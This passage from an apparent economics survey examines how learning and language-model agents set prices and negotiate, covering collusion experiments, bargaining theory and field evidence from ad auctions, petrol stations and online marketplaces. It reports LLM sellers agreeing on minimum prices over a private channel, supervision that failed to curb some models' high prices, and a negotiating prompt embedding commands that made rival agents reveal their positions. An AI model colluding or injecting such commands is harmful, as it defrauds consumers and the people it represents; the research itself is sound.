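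The latest version of the paper, from August 2026, adds a prompt that values earlier profit more than later profit and a test of GPT-5.2, a model released two years after the original experiment. The table shows averages over the last 50 rounds, with the profit gain calculated from the average profits:

| | Price | Profit per seller | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 1.47 | 22.3 | 0% |
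| GPT-4, undercutting prompt | 1.69 | 28.6 | 55% |
| GPT-4, undercutting prompt with preference for earlier profit | 1.69 | 28.3 | 52% |
| GPT-5.2, profit prompt | 1.79 | 27.2 | 43% |
| Monopoly benchmark | 1.92 | 33.8 | 100% |

GPT-5.2's prices varied a lot around their average of 1.79. If both sellers had charged that price in every run, each would have earned about 32 rather than 27.

Sellers that hold these prices have regret that does not shrink over time. On the scale used in earlier sections, where profits are a hundredth of those in the table, two sellers that both hold a price of 1.70 earn 0.304 each. Either could have earned 0.321 by always charging 1.57 while its rival stayed at 1.70. Each seller's external regret is therefore 0.017 a round, about 6% of its profit, for as long as both hold their prices. Swap regret is at least as large. Language models that settle on such prices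 are not learning as the convergence theorem assumes, however well they do in Park and colleagues' tests.

Prices may stay high because sellers don't see what other prices would have earned. When Asker and colleagues gave Q-learning sellers this information, prices fell substantially, and an experiment could give language models the same information. Prices may also stay high because the sellers expect a price cut to provoke retaliation.

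### Fear of price wars

Fish and colleagues tested the second explanation by changing the agents' notes. They went back to an early round of a completed run, replaced the agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, erased its other notes, and asked it for a price again. Across 3,024 trials, prices rose by an average of 0.039. The increase was 0.058 under the undercutting prompt and 0.020 under the profit prompt, where the agents already wrote more about avoiding price wars.

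When the researchers erased the same notes but inserted sentences about undercutting instead, prices fell by 0.038. The content of the sentences therefore affects prices, even if erasing the notes does too. This is good evidence that a concern about price wars can raise prices, but it doesn't show how much of the original price increase came from that concern. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned price wars.

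The evidence that agents actually retaliate is weaker. Under the profit prompt, an agent's price was on average about 0.10 lower for every 1.00 its rival had cut in the previous round, and the effect faded over several rounds. Under the undercutting prompt, the reaction was only 0.02. In the earlier example, a seller immediately gained 0.032 from a one-round cut from 1.78 to 1.61. Reactions of the size found under the profit prompt would later cost it only about 0.018, so on average they would not deter the cut. A few reactions may have been severe even though the average was small, but the agents may also be avoiding price wars that their rivals would not start.

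### Markets that mix models

Competing firms may buy their software from different companies. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, put four sellers in a logit market with the same costs and demand parameters as the baseline. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The sellers used the cheapest current models from four companies: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek's Flash model. Lee set each model's reasoning to the lowest available level and ran 20 markets of 200 rounds for each combination. The table gives averages for the last 50 rounds, and a market counts as settled if prices changed in at most five of those rounds.

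| Sellers | Price | Profit gain | Markets that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% | 19 of 20 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% | 20 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% | 14 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% | 16 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 2.06 | 35% | 1 of 20 |
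| Two Claude, two GPT | 1.55 | −4% | 3 of 20 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | 1.55 | −11% | 2 of 20 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% | 5 of 20 |

Profit gain can be low even when prices are high. In 14 of the 20 all-GPT markets, prices drifted to around 3, which was so far above the monopoly price that most customers stopped buying. A regulator who looked only at profits would mistake these markets for competitive ones.

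Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. The average profit gain was 31% in mixed markets and 40% in markets with a single model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Gemini appeared to raise profits in mixed markets, and Claude appeared to lower them when Gemini was absent. However, the evidence for individual pairs is weak after correcting for the number of comparisons. The clearest fall was in the market with one of each model.

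Opening prices help explain the pattern. Every Gemini agent opened at 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds, after which Gemini and Claude agents rarely changed them. Markets with Gemini agents, which started at higher prices, also tended to settle at higher ones.

The agents that held prices up earned less than those that followed. In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek agents, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and had a profit gain of 59%, while DeepSeek charged 1.79 and had a profit gain of 87%. When Fish and colleagues matched their two prompts against each other, the profit-prompt agent also charged more and earned less. The optimiser and learner studied by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues divide their profits in a similar way in the baseline logit market.

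Punishment does not seem to keep prices high in Lee's markets. After round 30, Gemini agents responded to a new undercut with a price cut only 22% of the time, and Claude agents only 18%. If all four sellers charge the monopoly price, any one of them could raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 a round by cutting its price to 1.50, so each has an external regret of at least 0.14 a round. An agent might still have learned not to undercut from the first 30 rounds, when both Gemini and Claude agents responded to about half of new undercuts.

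However, caution cannot explain why the four all-Gemini markets stayed at 3.00. Each seller earned about 0.03 a round, less than half the competitive profit. A seller that alone cut its price to 2.00 would have earned about 0.49. Even if the others had retaliated and all prices had fallen to the competitive level, that seller would have earned more than it did at 3.00. The outcome was a failure to experiment, much like the faulty learning in Asker and colleagues' simulations, although the agents described it as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

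### Which differences between sellers matter

Keppo and colleagues found that some kinds of difference lower prices much more than others. Their results, as percentages above the competitive price, were:

| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One language model, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
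| One language model, one Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
| One larger and one smaller language model | 21% |

Differences in patience and data between sellers affect the conditions for tacit collusion, because a short-sighted seller cares little about retaliation and a seller that cannot see its rival's past prices has trouble detecting a price cut. A difference in model size changes neither patience nor data, and in these experiments the larger model led and the smaller one followed. Lee may have found no general benefit from mixing companies' models because all of the sellers had the same goal and the same data.

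Adding a third patient agent raised prices relative to the competitive level, but adding more lowered them. Prices were 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. The rise from two sellers to three may be partly due to how the markup is measured, because adding a seller usually lowers the competitive price from which the percentage is calculated. Lee's four-seller Claude markets had a profit gain of 79%, so four sellers are not always enough for competition.

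Sellers can also divide a market. Lin and co-authors (2024) had two language-model firms sell two products, and each firm could make one of the products more cheaply than its rival. The firms chose quantities and could not communicate. According to Lee, each firm withdrew from the product that its rival could make more cheaply. Such a split was a Nash equilibrium in the market-division game described earlier, but whether it is one here depends on the cost gap. If demand is linear and the gap is small, both firms sell both products in the competitive outcome, so complete withdrawal requires each firm to give up current profit.

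*Institutional AI* (2026), by Bracale Syrnikov and co-authors, repeated this experiment with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Lee reports that pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. Buying models from different suppliers therefore offers little protection against collusion in this setting as well.

*LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) analyzes the opposite case theoretically, with two sellers that rely on the same model and so share its built-in biases. The shared model resembles the umpire in a correlated equilibrium because it can coordinate sellers that never communicate. But in the baseline logit market, it can keep prices high only if the sellers follow its recommendations even when a lower price would immediately earn them more.

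### Agents that can communicate

Agents can reach explicit agreements more easily when they can message each other. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing experiment in which three to eight agents sold goods with the same wholesale price, each instructed to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, the agents began to collude almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. In its first message, one agent warned that a price war would hurt everyone's margins and offered to coordinate "who covers which niches".

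The agents colluded without instructions to form a cartel or a long period of learning. Having more sellers did not prevent collusion, although among Keppo and colleagues' agents that did not communicate, it almost disappeared in markets with five sellers.

When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but Bertrand sellers with equal costs also match prices when they compete. Distinguishing collusion from competition requires knowing how far the matched price was above the wholesale price, which Anthropic does not report.

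Similar agents don't always cooperate. Anthropic found that agents playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could communicate all chose the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

### Do the prompts suggest the answer?

An instruction not to undermine profitability could discourage price cuts, so high prices under the profit prompt alone would be weak evidence of spontaneous collusion. The undercutting prompt is a better test because it draws attention to the benefits of a lower price, and it still produces a profit gain of about 55%. Lee's prompt mentions neither undercutting nor coordination, and it led to very different results with different models, so the wording alone cannot explain the high prices.

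Fish and colleagues also checked whether the undercutting prompt lowered prices because it told agents that lower prices sell more. When asked whether this was true, agents with either prompt answered correctly in 20 out of 20 trials, so the difference in prices more likely comes from what the prompts emphasise.

Small changes in a prompt's emphasis can have large effects. Fish and colleagues ran auctions in which two bidders placed the same value on an item and the winner paid its own bid. Each bidder's average profit was 11.5% of the item's value when the prompt stressed that lower winning bids are more profitable, and 0.6% when it stressed that higher bids win more often. Neves and Bussmann (2026), in *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, simulated a Bertrand market in English and Portuguese and found that the choice of language also affected the outcome.

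All of these pricing prompts set profit over time as the goal, and Keppo and colleagues' results with short-sighted agents show that the time horizon matters a great deal. But a vague preference for earlier profit made no difference to Fish and colleagues' GPT-4 agents. A firm that wants a language model to behave competitively may need to give it an explicit short horizon, which few firms would do voluntarily.

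Telling agents not to collude has mixed results. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to such instructions. According to Lee, a prohibition in the prompt did not reduce collusion in *Institutional AI*, but an external enforcement system did. In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez compared ways of supervising two sellers during a pricing game. Vetoing proposed prices brought Claude Sonnet 4's prices to the competitive level, and asking for revisions brought DeepSeek-Chat V3's below it. GPT-5.4 mini's prices stayed above the competitive level under every form of supervision they tried. A safeguard that works for one model therefore needs to be tested again before a firm relies on it for another.

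### Training data and new models

The baseline logit market appears in well-known papers, so it may be in the models' training data. Fish and colleagues multiplied all prices by 1, 3.2 or 10 in different runs, so memorized benchmark prices would not have helped much in their experiment. They also found high prices when demand varied randomly and when one seller's product was better. Lee's agents all opened at 2.50 or 3.00, which is further evidence against simple recall, because agents using a memorized monopoly price would be unlikely to all start at those prices.

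Models could still recognise the general situation. In Lee's experiment, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek agents used words such as "collude" or "collusion" in their notes in 21% to 34% of rounds. Fish and colleagues argue that learning from texts about antitrust would make the problem worse, since such texts keep accumulating and real pricing agents will have been trained on them too. This argument is convincing if the agents apply the same lessons in real markets. It is less convincing if they recognise a textbook exercise and give the textbook answer, which they might not do with hundreds of products, changing costs and unreliable sales data. Varying demand and quality in the experiments only partly addresses this concern.

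Fish and colleagues' results with GPT-5.2 show that high prices were not peculiar to GPT-4, and their follow-up work found the same tendency, to varying degrees, in Claude and Gemini models. But results for one model are a poor guide to how others from the same company will perform. GPT-5.2, with its reasoning set to high, earned well above the competitive profit, while GPT-5 nano, with minimal reasoning, set its prices too high to attract buyers.

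Lee expects the ranking of the four models to change within months, and even the current figures are imprecise. Lee ran the experiment in two batches on consecutive days. The average profit gain in the all-DeepSeek markets was 4% in the first batch and 43% in the second. Each batch had ten runs, so chance could account for the difference. A firm testing its own pricing agent would therefore need many more runs to estimate how much the agent raises prices.

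## Negotiating agents

The convergence theorem predicts very little about what two bargaining agents will agree on, because bargaining usually has many equilibria, whereas ordinary price competition between calibrated sellers has only one.

### The demand game

Suppose two agents have $10 to divide. Each names the amount it wants without seeing the other's demand. If the demands add up to $10 or less, each agent gets what it asked for. Otherwise both get nothing.

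Every exact split is a Nash equilibrium. If one agent demands 7 and the other 3, either would get nothing by asking for more and would give up money by asking for less. If an umpire tosses a coin to choose between 7–3 and 3–7, each agent can work out the other's demand from its own, so the result is a correlated equilibrium in which both receive 5 on average.

The agents can also do much worse. Suppose each independently demands 3 with probability $p$ and 7 otherwise. Demanding 3 always pays 3, and demanding 7 pays 7 only when the other agent demands 3, so it averages $7p$. When $p=3/7$, each agent earns 3 on average from either demand, and no other demand does better. Both demand 7 and get nothing in $(4/7)^2=16/49$ of rounds, or about 33%. In another 18%, both demand 3 and leave $4 unclaimed.

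The agents can even deadlock permanently. If both always demand 10, each correctly forecasts the other's demand, and any demand it could make would earn zero. An agent that breaks ties by choosing the largest demand will therefore keep demanding 10.

| Pattern of play | Average earnings | Rounds without a deal |
|---|---|---|
| Always 7 and 3 | 7, 3 | 0% |
| Coin toss between 7–3 and 3–7 | 5, 5 | 0% |
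| Independent mixing over 3 and 7 | 3, 3 | 33% |
| Both always demand 10 | 0, 0 | 100% |

Calibrated agents could follow any of these patterns forever. The pattern they reach depends on their history, on convention and on how their owners designed them.

### Which split adaptive agents reach

In 1993 the economist Peyton Young modelled how a bargaining convention might form. Two populations, say landlords and tenants, each send one bargainer to every round. The bargainers look up a random sample of recent rounds and make the demand that would have earned the most against the other side's demands in that sample. Occasionally one of them makes a mistake and demands an arbitrary amount.

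If no one makes mistakes, the populations settle on one exact split and stay there. Mistakes can move them off it, more easily when the split is lopsided. In one example, landlords get 7, tenants get 3, and everyone samples 35 rounds.

1. Tenants mistakenly demand 4 in five of the rounds that a landlord looks up.
2. Demanding 7 would have succeeded in the other 30 rounds, for an average of 6.
3. Demanding 6 would have succeeded every time, which also averages 6, so the landlord may as well concede a dollar.

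At 5–5, conceding becomes as good as holding firm only after seven such mistakes. The side with the larger share gives way sooner, because a dollar is a smaller fraction of what it gets. When mistakes are rare, the populations in the long run spend nearly all their time at the split hardest to dislodge, which here is 5–5. If landlords sampled twice as many rounds as tenants, a few odd demands would influence them less, and the favoured split would be 7–3.

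However, an equal split can take a very long time to emerge. If tenants make a mistake in one round out of 100, they make five or more mistakes in about one in 40,000 stretches of 35 rounds, and seven or more in about one in 19 million. An unequal convention could therefore outlast the market in which it formed, and the first few deals may matter more than the forces that eventually favour an equal split.

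Real bargainers also deviate on purpose. Naidu, Hwang and Bowles (2009) allowed only deviations that would benefit the deviator if enough others did the same, and showed that this can change which bargain lasts. In the example above, the equal split still lasts, because the easiest way to move away from the 7–3 split was already for tenants to ask for more.

An owner can also try to choose the split in advance. Thomas Schelling observed in 1960 that handing a negotiation to an agent whose incentives differ from one's own can be an advantage, and *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) notes that people can choose an AI agent's preferences quite flexibly. An agent that always demands 7 will get it when playing against a calibrated learner, which learns to demand 3. If both owners deploy agents that always demand 7, neither gets anything.

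### Agents that can pay one another

*Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos, 2024) studies owners who let their agents pay each other. Each owner sets a rule for what its agent pays after each outcome, and the agents then learn to play with low external regret, counting the payments as part of their earnings.

In the demand game, suppose the agents are stuck in the mixed pattern, earning 3 each. One owner promises that its agent will pay the other a large sum whenever its own demand is not 7. Its agent learns to demand 7, the other learns to demand 3, and the payments eventually stop. The first owner's earnings rise from 3 to 7. If the first owner made the same promise with a demand of 9, the other owner would earn only 1, but could cancel the promise by sending the payments back, which would return both to 3. Kolumbus and colleagues used this argument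 to prove that in two-player games, no equilibrium with payments leaves either owner worse off than without them.

Payments can also sustain behaviour that no correlated equilibrium of the original game allows. In the paper's prisoner's dilemma, both agents defect and earn 1/3 each when there are no payments. If one agent pays the other slightly more than 1/3 for cooperating, the other learns to cooperate, and the paying agent's owner earns almost 5/3.

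These gains can come at a third party's expense. In a second-price auction, the bidder with the highest value can pay the others a tiny amount for bidding zero, which eliminates the auctioneer's revenue. The auctioneer does slightly better in a first-price auction. With values of 1 and 0.5, mean-based bidders normally push the price to about 0.5. The high-value owner does best by paying the other agent 0.25 whenever it bids zero. By the paper's formulas, the owners then earn about 0.56 and 0.25, instead of 0.50 and nothing, and the auctioneer's revenue falls to about 0.10. In both auctions, at least one owner gains by introducing payments when nobody else uses them.

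### Experiments with language-model negotiators

Testing the convergence theorem requires agents that meet many times and adjust to what happened before. Most experiments with language-model negotiators study single deals, so they show which tactics and models do well but provide little evidence about what outcomes learning would produce.

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro et al., 2025) describes the largest of these, a tournament in which participants wrote prompts for agents that all ran on the same model. The agents conducted more than 180,000 negotiations over a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. Agents with warm prompts reached more deals. Those with dominant prompts got better terms when they reached a deal, but created less value for the two sides together. The demand game has a similar trade-off, since an agent that demands 7 must reach a deal at least 71% as often as one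 that demands 5 to earn as much. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, cautions in Walsh's article *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives.

The prompt with the best overall results told its agent to prepare in detail before making offers, and that agent reached agreement 81% of the time. The agent that claimed the most value was prompted to embed commands in its messages that made the other agent reveal its position, a trick that wouldn't work on most people. Vaccaro and co-authors studied only single encounters, so the targeted agents could not learn to avoid the trick. Any learning was done by the participants, who refined their prompts before the tournament.

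*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated markets with up to 100 customer agents and 300 business agents, and ran each experiment five times. When the customer agents received the three best-matching businesses, the best models came close to the highest possible consumer benefit. Increasing the number of search results from three to 100 reduced that benefit by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

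The customers' agents also strongly favored the first offer, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time and almost never choosing the third. Bansal and colleagues note that their markets were static, so neither side had to learn from earlier deals. In a repeated market, businesses' agents could learn that speed matters more than price. If the bias persisted at higher prices, the businesses' agents could, without coordinating, charge close to the most each customer would pay.

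In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents bought and sold real belongings on behalf of 69 employees. In the run that counted, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, without consulting the employees. Anthropic also ran three parallel versions of the market. In two of them, each person was randomly assigned Claude Haiku 4.5 or the stronger Claude Opus 4.5, with equal probability. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less, differences of 12% to 13% of the average price. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Each item sold at most once per run, so no pair of agents could learn by negotiating the same sale repeatedly.

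Telling agents to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher prices that aggressive sellers had asked for. This is consistent with the tournament, where everyone used the same model and some prompts contained elaborate strategies. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), in which agents traded books on behalf of employees in six offices, also found that the choice of model mattered more than the instructions. The main shortcoming was that agents knew too little about their owners. After a five-minute chat, an agent ranked pairs of books in the same order as its owner 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic re-ran these markets dozens of times to compare models and instructions, not to let agents learn.

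A negotiation can fail even when the agents bargain well. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) found that even the strongest agents missed some worthwhile trades. The paper cites Myerson and Satterthwaite's 1983 proof that when buyers and sellers have private values, no voluntary, unsubsidised system can complete every worthwhile trade without giving someone a reason to lie.

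Other failures look more like poor adaptation. *LLM Rationalis?* compared people with four language models and found that the models stuck to extreme positions regardless of who had more leverage, while people adjusted smoothly. An agent that ignores its rival's bargaining position is unlikely to choose a best response, which the theorem requires.

A few studies do involve repeated encounters. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), agents negotiate in groups and revise their criteria for trusting one another between episodes. As the title suggests, knowing whom to trust does not guarantee agreement. The repeated games in Kang's experiments include battle of the sexes, in which two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. Kang expects agents that plan ahead to reach a particular cooperative equilibrium only once something helps them choose among the alternatives.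 A direct test of the theorem in bargaining would also have to record each agent's forecasts over many rounds and compare them with the other agent's demands.

### Separate agents and shared resources

Many negotiations between agents will concern shared resources rather than sales. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared one agent acting for everyone with teams in which each user had their own agent. They used 77 scenarios, usually with 20 runs of each arrangement. The table gives results for teams that could exchange messages, as a percentage of the best achievable outcome:

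| Shared resource | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic appointments | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In a fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips, and one user made a special request. A single agent met the request about twice as often as a team did.

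The computing budget resembles a demand game with more players, because the users' jobs always needed more than the budget allowed. In one scenario, four users wanted 288 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) from a budget of 100 million. Agents wasted some of the budget on jobs they never finished, but many did nothing. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6-sol and from 66% to 10% with Sonnet 5.

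Sending a message often didn't help, because the other agent might act before reading it. In at least 94% of completed team runs of the group bookings, the agent that placed the order had been sent the special request, but it had the request in view only 47% to 67% of the time. When Paliskara and colleagues re-ran failed bookings and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73% of the Opus 5 runs and 62% of the Sonnet 5 runs met the request.

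For the computing budget, adding a team lead helped at every team size, even when the lead could only give advice. An advisory lead acts much like the umpire in a correlated equilibrium. However, the agents may have followed its advice because they tend to follow instructions rather than because it served their own users. The experiments also compared separate runs and did not examine whether agents would learn to share better with practice.

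### What would count as collusion

Collusion in bargaining could take two forms. Agents on one side of a market could hold out together against the other side, as the bidders do in the auctions with payments. Or two agents on opposite sides could agree on a deal that benefits them or their developers at the expense of the people they represent.

Tough demands alone are poor evidence that agents are coordinating. If every landlord's agent demands 7 and every tenant's agent accepts 3, each landlord's agent is choosing its best response, so the pattern can persist without coordination between landlords. But if a tenant can choose between two landlords, the landlords could undercut each other, and keeping demands high would require patience, payments or an agreement.

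The clearest experimental evidence of agents on the same side acting together comes from Anthropic's pricing experiment, in which sellers with a private channel agreed on minimum prices. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) cites several other studies in which language-model agents colluded when they had the incentive or a channel to do so. Project Deal and Magentic Marketplace were not designed to test for collusion.

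Evidence that opposing agents collude against their owners is much weaker. Agents do make deals their owners wouldn't want. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes an agent that paid $900 for a phone although its user had hoped to spend $500. That overspending does not show that the two agents were working together, and Bansal and colleagues attribute the losses in their own markets to agents' mistakes rather than to conflicting incentives.

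Developers could create such a conflict by accident. Agents in Vaccaro and co-authors' tournament were ranked partly on how satisfied the opposing agent was with the negotiation. Training agents on a similar score could teach them to give away their owners' money to please each other. Owners might not notice, since participants in Project Deal rated deals made by Haiku and Opus as almost equally fair, at 4.06 and 4.05 on a seven-point scale where 4 was balanced.

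## Evidence from deployed pricing and bidding systems

The convergence theorem assumes that agents respond well to what their rivals do. Search engines hold the best records for testing this assumption, because they can recompute what an advertiser would have won and paid with any other bid. Studies of petrol stations, online shops and landlords can show whether prices rose after sellers adopted software, but they seldom show what a seller would have earned at another price.

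### Regret in search advertising

Bing ranks the ads competing for a search by bid and quality. An advertiser pays only if the searcher clicks its ad, and the price is the lowest bid that would have kept the ad's position. Auction records are not enough to calculate an advertiser's regret, because only the advertiser knows what a click is worth to it. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) therefore estimates the value of a click and the regret together.

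Suppose an advertiser had made the same bid $b'$ throughout. Let $\Delta P(b')$ be the extra clicks this would have brought and $\Delta C(b')$ the extra cost. If a click is worth $v$, the advertiser's external regret is at most $\varepsilon$ when

$$v\,\Delta P(b')\le \Delta C(b')+\varepsilon\quad\text{for every } b'.$$

For example, suppose an advertiser's bids brought 100 clicks for $100. A fixed higher bid would have brought 150 clicks for $200, and a fixed lower bid 60 clicks for $40. The extra 50 clicks would have cost $2 each, and giving up 40 clicks would have saved $1.50 each. The advertiser therefore has no regret if a click is worth between $1.50 and $2.

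If the higher bid had instead cost only $150, the advertiser would have some regret whatever a click is worth, because it should have bid more if a click is worth over $1 and less if it is worth under $1.50. Regret is lowest when a click is worth $1.22. At that value, the advertiser earned $22 and would have earned $33 with either fixed bid, so its regret is about $11.

Nekipelov and colleagues applied this method to one week of bids from nine accounts in the same industry. They chose accounts that probably used software, because their bids changed often, up to several times an hour. Each account had many listings, meaning combinations of an ad and a keyword. For about 30% of listings, regret was practically zero for some assumed value of a click. In the rest, the shortfall from the best fixed bid was spread roughly evenly between 0% and 40%. Just under half of all listings had low regret,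 if that means a shortfall of up to 10%.

These are minimum figures, because the method assigns each advertiser whichever value gives it the lowest regret. If extra clicks get steadily more expensive, an advertiser that never changes its bid has no measured regret, because some value always makes a constant bid optimal. Of the two listings that Nekipelov and colleagues show in detail, the one with the steadier bids had the lower regret. Some of the 30% may therefore have been inactive rather than good at learning.

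The convergence theorem also requires low swap regret, which is harder to achieve than low external regret. Hartline points out that any value consistent with low swap regret is also consistent with low external regret, but the reverse need not hold. Testing for swap regret could therefore lower the share of listings that pass, but not raise it.

### Do bidders best-respond?

Noti and Syrgkanis (2020), in *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning*, tested which learning rule best predicts what advertisers do next. They used two weeks of Bing data on several thousand bidders for 13 popular keywords. In one test, they predicted the last tenth of each advertiser's bids from the rest. In a harder test, they used night-time bids to predict daytime bids on days when an advertiser bid much more during the day. The table shows the average percentage error, without outliers:

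| Prediction rule | Ordinary test | Night to day |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to the previous hour | 27.4% | 19.7% |
| Best response to all past hours | 23.8% | 16.8% |
| Small steps towards higher profit | 12.0% | 16.5% |
| Trend in the last two bids, ignoring profit | 10.7% | 22.1% |

Online gradient descent, which takes small steps, guarantees low external regret under the study's assumptions. In the ordinary test, it predicted bids far better than either best-response rule. However, the rule that ignored profit did even better, so much of this success may be due only to bids changing slowly. The night-to-day test is more informative because past bids were a poor guide there. The rules that used profit predicted better in that test, which suggests that advertisers do respond to what they could earn.

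The poor results for best response do not refute Foster and Vohra's model, because its players respond to calibrated forecasts, and the previous hour and the average of all past hours may not be calibrated forecasts of the next hour. But in the model, a bid jumps whenever a new forecast makes a different bid optimal, while most advertisers seem to adjust more gradually.

Many advertisers also wanted something other than profit from clicks. When Noti and Syrgkanis allowed for bidders preferring a particular level of visibility, predictions improved for 68% of bidders. An advertiser that pays extra to be seen may appear to have high regret even if it is getting what it wants.

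Regret-based methods also seem to work on people. Hartline, Nisan and Noti (2017) estimated bidders' values by assuming that values with lower regret are more likely, and this method predicted the results of laboratory experiments better than classical models did. *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016) tested the accuracy of such estimates in a controlled auction experiment. Low regret is therefore a reasonable approximation for some bidders, but nobody has shown that advertisers' forecasts are calibrated.

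### Explanations for a price rise

At least five mechanisms could raise prices after sellers adopt pricing software, and they have different implications:

| Mechanism | Must rivals adopt too? | Other predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Programs learn to punish price cuts | Usually | Prices rise after a delay |
| Programs react faster to rivals | Not always | If only one seller is faster, it charges less |
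| Sellers share a vendor that coordinates them | Yes, from the same vendor | Rivals with other software have no effect |
| Sellers pool their data | Yes, in the same pool | Prices follow demand more closely, up and down |
| Each seller estimates demand better | No | Monopolists' prices change too |

Only the first of these matches what Calvano and colleagues' programs learned to do. Faster reactions and better demand estimates can raise prices even when every seller is competing. A shared vendor can coordinate its customers without any learning, by recommending the prices that maximise their joint profit.

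### Petrol stations

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied how stations' margins changed. They did not know which stations had adopted the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in pricing behaviour, such as more frequent price changes or faster reactions to rivals. Most of these sudden changes occurred around 2017, as one would expect if they reflected adoption.

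Comparing adopters with other stations could still mislead, because a station might buy software when it already expects its margins to rise. The researchers therefore used adoption decisions by each brand's headquarters to predict which stations would adopt. This removes the effect of a station manager's knowledge of local conditions, but not the effect of other changes that headquarters made at the same time.

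In a 2020 working paper, Assad and co-authors estimated that adopting algorithmic pricing raised gas stations' margins by 9%, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two stations, margins did not change when one adopted and rose by 28% when both did. The increase began about a year after both stations had adopted. A later version found that margins in three-station markets also rose only if all three adopted.

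Better estimation of demand is a poor explanation for this pattern, because it should also have helped local monopolists and stations whose rivals had not adopted. The year's delay suggests that the programs were learning to keep prices high, but faster reactions could have had the same effect without any such learning. A station that cuts its price gains a day of extra sales if its rival takes a day to match the cut, but almost nothing if the rival takes ten minutes. Faster matching makes tacit collusion easier once both stations have the software, and human managers might have taken a year to discover that they could charge more.

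Coordination through a shared vendor is also possible. According to Harrington (2024), many German stations adopted software from one company, a2i Systems. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) discusses how a vendor could act as the hub of a cartel with its customers as the spokes. The study did not identify which software each station used, so it could not compare pairs of stations that shared a vendor with pairs that did not. That comparison would help distinguish coordination by a vendor from learning by independent programs.

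### Online shops and marketplaces

Some online retailers can change their prices every hour, while others do so much less often. Brown and MacKay (2023) documented these differences in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* and modelled their effect on competition. An earlier version, Brown and MacKay (2019), used hourly prices of over-the-counter medicines at five large retailers.

If a slow seller sets its price first and knows that a fast seller will respond with its most profitable price, the slow seller has little reason to undercut, because the fast seller will immediately lower its own price. Both prices then end up above the competitive level, as they do when an optimiser commits to a fixed price against a calibrated learner. The fast seller charges less and earns more than the slow one, and neither punishes the other.

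The data support the model's assumption that retailers differ in speed. They are weaker evidence that speed raises prices, because retailers also differ in costs, delivery and reputation. Gelman (2026), in *What’s ‘algorithmic coercion,’ and why is it making things we buy more expensive?*, reports MacKay's argument that advanced pricing algorithms could leave buyers worse off than collusion between sellers would. MacKay calls this "algorithmic coercion" and thinks it may be happening in several industries, but his research did not examine which companies do it.

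On large marketplaces, many independent sellers use repricing tools, which follow simple rules such as undercutting the cheapest rival. In *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, Musolff studied third-party sellers on Amazon before and after they adopted these tools. Sellers cut their own prices by about 17% on average, and market prices fell by about 10%.

Companies that make repricing tools have responded with "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a seller's price to encourage rivals to raise theirs. In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, rivals did follow, and market prices eventually rose by an average of 11.4%. If a market had first seen the average fall of 10%, this rise would return prices almost exactly to where they started. In Musolff's model, which fits the data better than a standard model of price cycles, the average price over a cycle of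 undercutting and resetting is the monopoly price. These cycles were still rare, even among products with at least one seller using a repricing tool.

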